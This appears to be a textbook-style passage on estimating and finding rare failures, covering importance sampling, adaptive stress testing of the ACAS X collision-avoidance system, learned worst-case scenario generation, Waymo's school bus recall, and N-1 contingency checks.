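Estimating a small probability accurately takes even more trials than bounding it. In the earlier stock-ordering example, demand has a mean of 100 units and a standard deviation of 20. Suppose the company's depot can handle at most 195 units. If demand is Gaussian, it exceeds 195 with a probability of about one in a million, because 195 is 4.75 standard deviations above the mean. In a plain simulation with n draws, the relative error of the estimated probability is about

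√((1 − p)/(np))

An error of 10% therefore takes about 100/p draws, or 100 million, of which about 100 exceed the limit.

Importance sampling draws from a different distribution, in which overloads are common, and corrects for the change with weights. If f is the original density of demand and q is the density used for sampling, the estimate is

(1/n) × Σ f(dᵢ)/q(dᵢ), summed over the draws dᵢ above 195

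Let q be a Gaussian with mean 195 and the same standard deviation of 20. About half of the draws now exceed the limit. A draw of 195 has a weight of about 1/79,000 and a draw of 215 about 1/9,000,000, because f produces these values that much less often than q does. The expected value of the weighted average is the true probability.

To check how many draws this takes, let t = 4.75. The variance of one weighted draw, as a multiple of p², is

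e^(t²) × (1 − Φ(2t))/p² − 1 ≈ 5.4

with Φ as in the previous section. For a relative error of 10%, the program needs 5.4/0.1², or about 540 draws. The table gives the same calculation for other sampling distributions:

| Mean of the sampling distribution | Draws needed for a 10% error |
|---|---|
| 100 (plain simulation) | About 100 million |
| 150 | 10,300 |
| 195 | 540 |
| 290 | 34 million |

Sampling with a mean of 290 works badly, even though nearly every draw is an overload, because most real overloads are only slightly above 195 and this distribution hardly ever produces those. An estimate from 500 draws would usually be thousands of times too low. The weights would also be tiny, so the company would see no sign of the error in the results.

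The estimate can be misleading in the same way when there is a second kind of failure. Suppose the depot's conveyor also jams when demand falls below 10 units, which has a probability of about 3.4 in a million. A program that samples around 195 will almost never draw demand that low. It will report a failure rate of one in a million with a small margin of error, when the true rate is 4.4 in a million.

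Even a well-chosen sampling distribution can't correct a wrong nominal distribution. If the real standard deviation is 22 instead of 20, demand exceeds 195 nearly eight times as often. Past data may not show that difference because they contain few or no extreme demands.

### Searching for a likely path to failure

Importance sampling works well in this example because one number decides whether the depot fails. Many failures need several events in a certain order, and the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, use a search program that chooses the disturbances in a simulation step by step, such as a gust of wind or a pilot's turn. The program then learns from a score:

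score = Σ log p(xₜ | sₜ) + R if the system fails, or − d if it doesn't

Here xₜ is the disturbance at step t and sₜ is the state of the simulation. R is a reward for reaching a failure, and d is the miss distance, or how close a run came to failure. The miss distance guides the program towards failures it hasn't reached yet. The sum of logarithms favours likely disturbances. Without it, the program could return failures that no system can prevent, as when an oncoming car swerves into a vehicle's lane at the last moment.

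Suppose a company runs out of stock if demand over ten days exceeds the forecast by 200 units, and each day's demand is independent and normally distributed around the forecast with a standard deviation of 20. A one-day surge of 200 extra units is ten standard deviations above the mean and lowers the log-likelihood by 10²/2 = 50. Twenty extra units on each of the ten days lower it by only 10 × 1²/2 = 5. The ten-day excess is therefore e⁴⁵, or about 3 × 10¹⁹, times as likely as the surge, so the search will select it. A tester who writes scenarios by hand might try only the surge.

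Lee and colleagues use Monte Carlo tree search, which runs many simulations and records their results in a tree of choices. It runs more simulations on branches that have scored well, but still tries less-explored ones. The search requires no information about how the system works. As *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) explains, it only chooses seeds for the simulator's random number generators, so it doesn't have to control every sensor, aircraft and pilot model explicitly.

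Researchers tested prototypes of ACAS X, software that warns pilots of a possible collision and instructs them to climb or descend. They defined a failure as a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. A statistical model based on US radar data supplied starting positions for 100 pairs of aircraft likely to come into conflict. A program then searched over the pilots' manoeuvres and found a near mid-air collision in 18 of the 100 encounters.

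The program chose the manoeuvres to cause trouble, so this 18% isn't a failure rate. In ordinary simulations of nearly six million encounters, a later version of ACAS X had a near collision in about 1.7 of every 10,000. Ordinary simulation can estimate a rate of that size to 10% accuracy with only about 570,000 encounters. The search was more useful for explaining how the failures happen.

In several cases, the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds a pilot takes to respond to the first instruction, so one began climbing while below the other. In another case, one aircraft turned unusually fast while the other descended steeply. Lee and colleagues consider this combination very rare in practice, but their model assigned the encounter about twelve times the probability density of one of the altitude crossings. Densities for encounters of different lengths aren't strictly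 comparable, but the result is a reason to have experts review the encounters a search identifies as likely.

The researchers reported their findings to the ACAS X team while the system was still under development. They also describe a differential version of the method, which runs a new system and an old one side by side and rewards cases where only the new one fails. A company could use this version whenever it updates a scheduling model, because an update can improve average performance and still break plans that used to work.

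### Learning the worst cases

Another approach trains a model to generate harmful scenarios. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Worst-case generation via minimax optimization in Wasserstein space*, look for a transport map T, a function that moves each nominal scenario x to a more damaging one, T(x). For a decision θ with loss ℓ, the map maximises

E[ℓ(θ, T(x)) − ‖T(x) − x‖²/(2γ)]

The second term penalizes distance, and a larger γ permits larger moves. The mathematics is the same as for choosing a decision against an ambiguity set, but here the output is the worst-case scenarios, which a planner can inspect.

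In the stock-ordering example, suppose the company orders 125.6 units and γ is 1. The map then raises every demand above 121.6 by 9 units and lowers all others by 1, matching the costs of a missing unit and an unsold unit. For example, a demand of 123 becomes 132. The share of periods with a shortage rises from 10% to 14%.

The algorithm works on a set of sample scenarios:

1. Make a copy vᵢ of each nominal scenario xᵢ.
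2. Move each copy towards a higher loss, while the penalty pulls it back towards its original: vᵢ ← vᵢ + η(∂ℓ/∂v − (vᵢ − xᵢ)/γ).
3. Adjust the decision to reduce the average loss over the moved copies: θ ← θ − τ × average of ∂ℓ/∂θ.
4. Train a neural network to turn each xᵢ into its vᵢ.

The program repeats steps 2 to 4, using step sizes η and τ. A company can skip step 3 to stress-test a rule without changing it. Once trained, the network can produce a damaging version of a new scenario without another search.

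Step 2 can stop at the wrong demand. At a demand of 123, the company has units left over, so the loss grows at first as demand falls. The program therefore moves the copy down to 122 and stops there, where the loss minus the penalty is 3.1. That difference would be 17.1 at a demand of 132, but to get there the program would first have to pass through demands at which the company loses less.

The main convergence theorem excludes this problem by assuming a smooth loss and the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, under which the gradient in step 2 can vanish only at the true maximum. The number of iterations needed to bring the gradients below ε grows in proportion to 1/ε², so halving ε takes four times as many. The theorem guarantees only a decision that small changes can't noticeably improve, which may not be the best one. The proof also assumes access to the full nominal distribution and doesn't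 cover errors from limited samples or from the network in step 4.

The experiments are small. On a two-dimensional regression problem with 200 points, the algorithm needed 751 gradient evaluations to reach the same solution that an older method reached in 1,078. The researchers also trained maps on 1,000 handwritten digits and 2,000 small photographs, then used them to alter new images, some of which a classifier then misread. The published digit examples are the ones that changed most in five classes, so they illustrate the method but don't show how reliably it finds failures. None of the experiments involves an operational decision with hard constraints.

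Some apparent failures come from the test case rather than the system being tested. In image tests, if a map alters a 4 until people would read it as a 9, a classifier that labels it "9" is right. Similarly, a power-outage scenario in which electricity appears from nowhere doesn't reveal a fault in a dispatch rule. The distance penalty discourages such scenarios but doesn't exclude them, so they need a separate feasibility check. The penalty also doesn't measure probability. It is the same for raising demand from 100 to 109 as from 140 to 149, although a demand of 149 is much rarer than one of 109.

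In their 2026 tutorial, Cheng and colleagues apply the method to dividing money among six investment funds. They trained a flow model on daily returns up to the end of 2024, generated scenarios from it, and chose one portfolio for these scenarios and four for worst-case versions of them, with γ between 0.01 and 10. On later data, the portfolio with γ = 0.1 did best, so a stronger adversary didn't always lead to a better decision. But they identified this value using the test data, and a company would have to choose γ beforehand.

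The tutorial's stress test is also weak. It lowers the return of every fund by 0.1 percentage points a day. Because the shares in each portfolio add up to 1, every portfolio also loses 0.1 percentage points a day, whatever it contains. Over a year of trading, this takes about 22% off each portfolio's final value and leaves their ranking almost unchanged. Cheng and colleagues describe the test as intentionally simple and acknowledge a substantial gap between the theory and its implementation with neural networks. A test that hit some funds harder than others would reveal more about which portfolio is robust.

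### A failure found in service

Waymo's December 2025 recall involved a failure that became visible only on public roads. Its cars slowed or stopped for school buses with flashing lights, but some drove on before the lights went off. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* quotes the company's explanation from the recall documents. The software was also designed not to hold up priority vehicles, including school buses, so the car could move on if the software calculated that it might be blocking the bus. By this account, the failure came from a conflict between stopping for a school bus and staying out of its way.

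Waymo's school bus violations were rare per trip but probably much more common per encounter with a school bus. In November 2025, its cars were committing about 1.5 violations a week in Austin, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Waymo issuing recall over safety concerns involving school buses*. The company's fleet makes over half a million trips a week, according to the Los Angeles Times's *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars after some failed to avoid flooded roads* (2026). That would be about three violations per million trips. At that rate, a tester would need about a million randomly chosen trips for a 95% chance of seeing one.

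Waymo also says that its cars handle thousands of school bus encounters a week (quoted in Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). If the number is 3,000, the violation rate is about one in 2,000 encounters, and 6,000 simulated encounters would be enough. These figures are rough because they combine violations in one city with national totals from different months, but they still show how much a tester gains by concentrating on the right situation. The tester would also have to vary details such as where the car stops and how long the bus waits, because the cars evidently passed many buses without trouble.

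The failure continued after it was discovered. Waymo updated the software by November 17 and said its cars now handled school buses better than human drivers. But by late January, the Austin school district had documented 23 violations, and Blad reports that they continued after the recall. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that the US road safety regulator later opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, because most of the violations came after it.

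Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026. The 3/n rule also works for time, so ten school weeks without a citation would put the 95% upper bound at 0.3 a week, well below the earlier 1.5. But this bound holds only if conditions and reporting stayed the same, and it covers only violations that someone recorded.

Waymo has recalled vehicles for driving into flooded roads and closed freeway lanes. It issued another recall after a car obeyed a police officer's directions, briefly lost sight of the officer when something blocked its view, and then had a collision (The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*). Testing hand signals and blocked views separately could miss that failure, because it required a hand signal followed by a blocked view.

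### Testing every case on a list

Power grid operators use rules, rather than a search, to decide which failures to prepare for. Under the N-1 rule, a grid must stay within its limits after losing any one component, such as a line or a generator. The N-1-1 rule adds a second loss, after operators have had time to adjust the system.

Suppose three identical lines carry 120 megawatts (MW) to a town, and each can carry up to 60 MW. If one line fails, the other two carry 60 MW each, so the grid passes N-1. If a second line fails at the same moment, the last one would have to carry 120 MW, twice its limit. But if the operators start a 60 MW generator in the town before the second line fails, the last line has to carry only 60 MW, which is within its limit. The grid therefore passes N-1-1, although it couldn't survive losing two lines at once.

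For a grid with 1,000 components, N-1-1 requires up to 999,000 tests, twice the number of pairs, because the adjustment between failures may depend on which component fails first. At a tenth of a second per test, the tests would take about 28 hours on one processor, compared with under two minutes for N-1. Operators also have to repeat the tests when demand or generation changes, since a grid that is safe at night may not be safe at the evening peak.

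A company can apply the same rule to its warehouses. In the allocation example, losing warehouse 1 leaves room for 70 units, losing warehouse 2 leaves 80, and losing warehouse 3 leaves 90. An order of 100 units therefore fails all three tests, while an order of 70 passes them all, which proves that it has a feasible plan after any single closure.

The proof covers only the cases on the list, which may leave out combined failures, such as a flood closing two warehouses or a storm bringing down several power lines. The company can find such combinations through searches and incident reports, add them to the list, and test them after every update.

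A search that finds no failures is much weaker evidence than a complete list of passed tests. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that in the other 82 aircraft encounters, either no near collision was possible or the program failed to find one. Formal verification can settle such questions by proving that no failure exists in a mathematical model of the system. But it scales poorly to large systems, so engineers often simplify the model or verify only part of it, and the proof then covers only that simplified model or part.

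Some sets can be covered completely without running every case. The backward calculation for the battery, for example, covers every possible charge with a single inequality. Other sets are small enough to test case by case. The scheduling problem with six jobs has 720 possible orderings, and a company could run a fully deterministic model on each one and check every schedule. If all 720 pass, the order in which a planner lists those six jobs can't cause an infeasible schedule, as long as the rest of the prompt and the computing setup stay the same. Adding a seventh job would require new tests.
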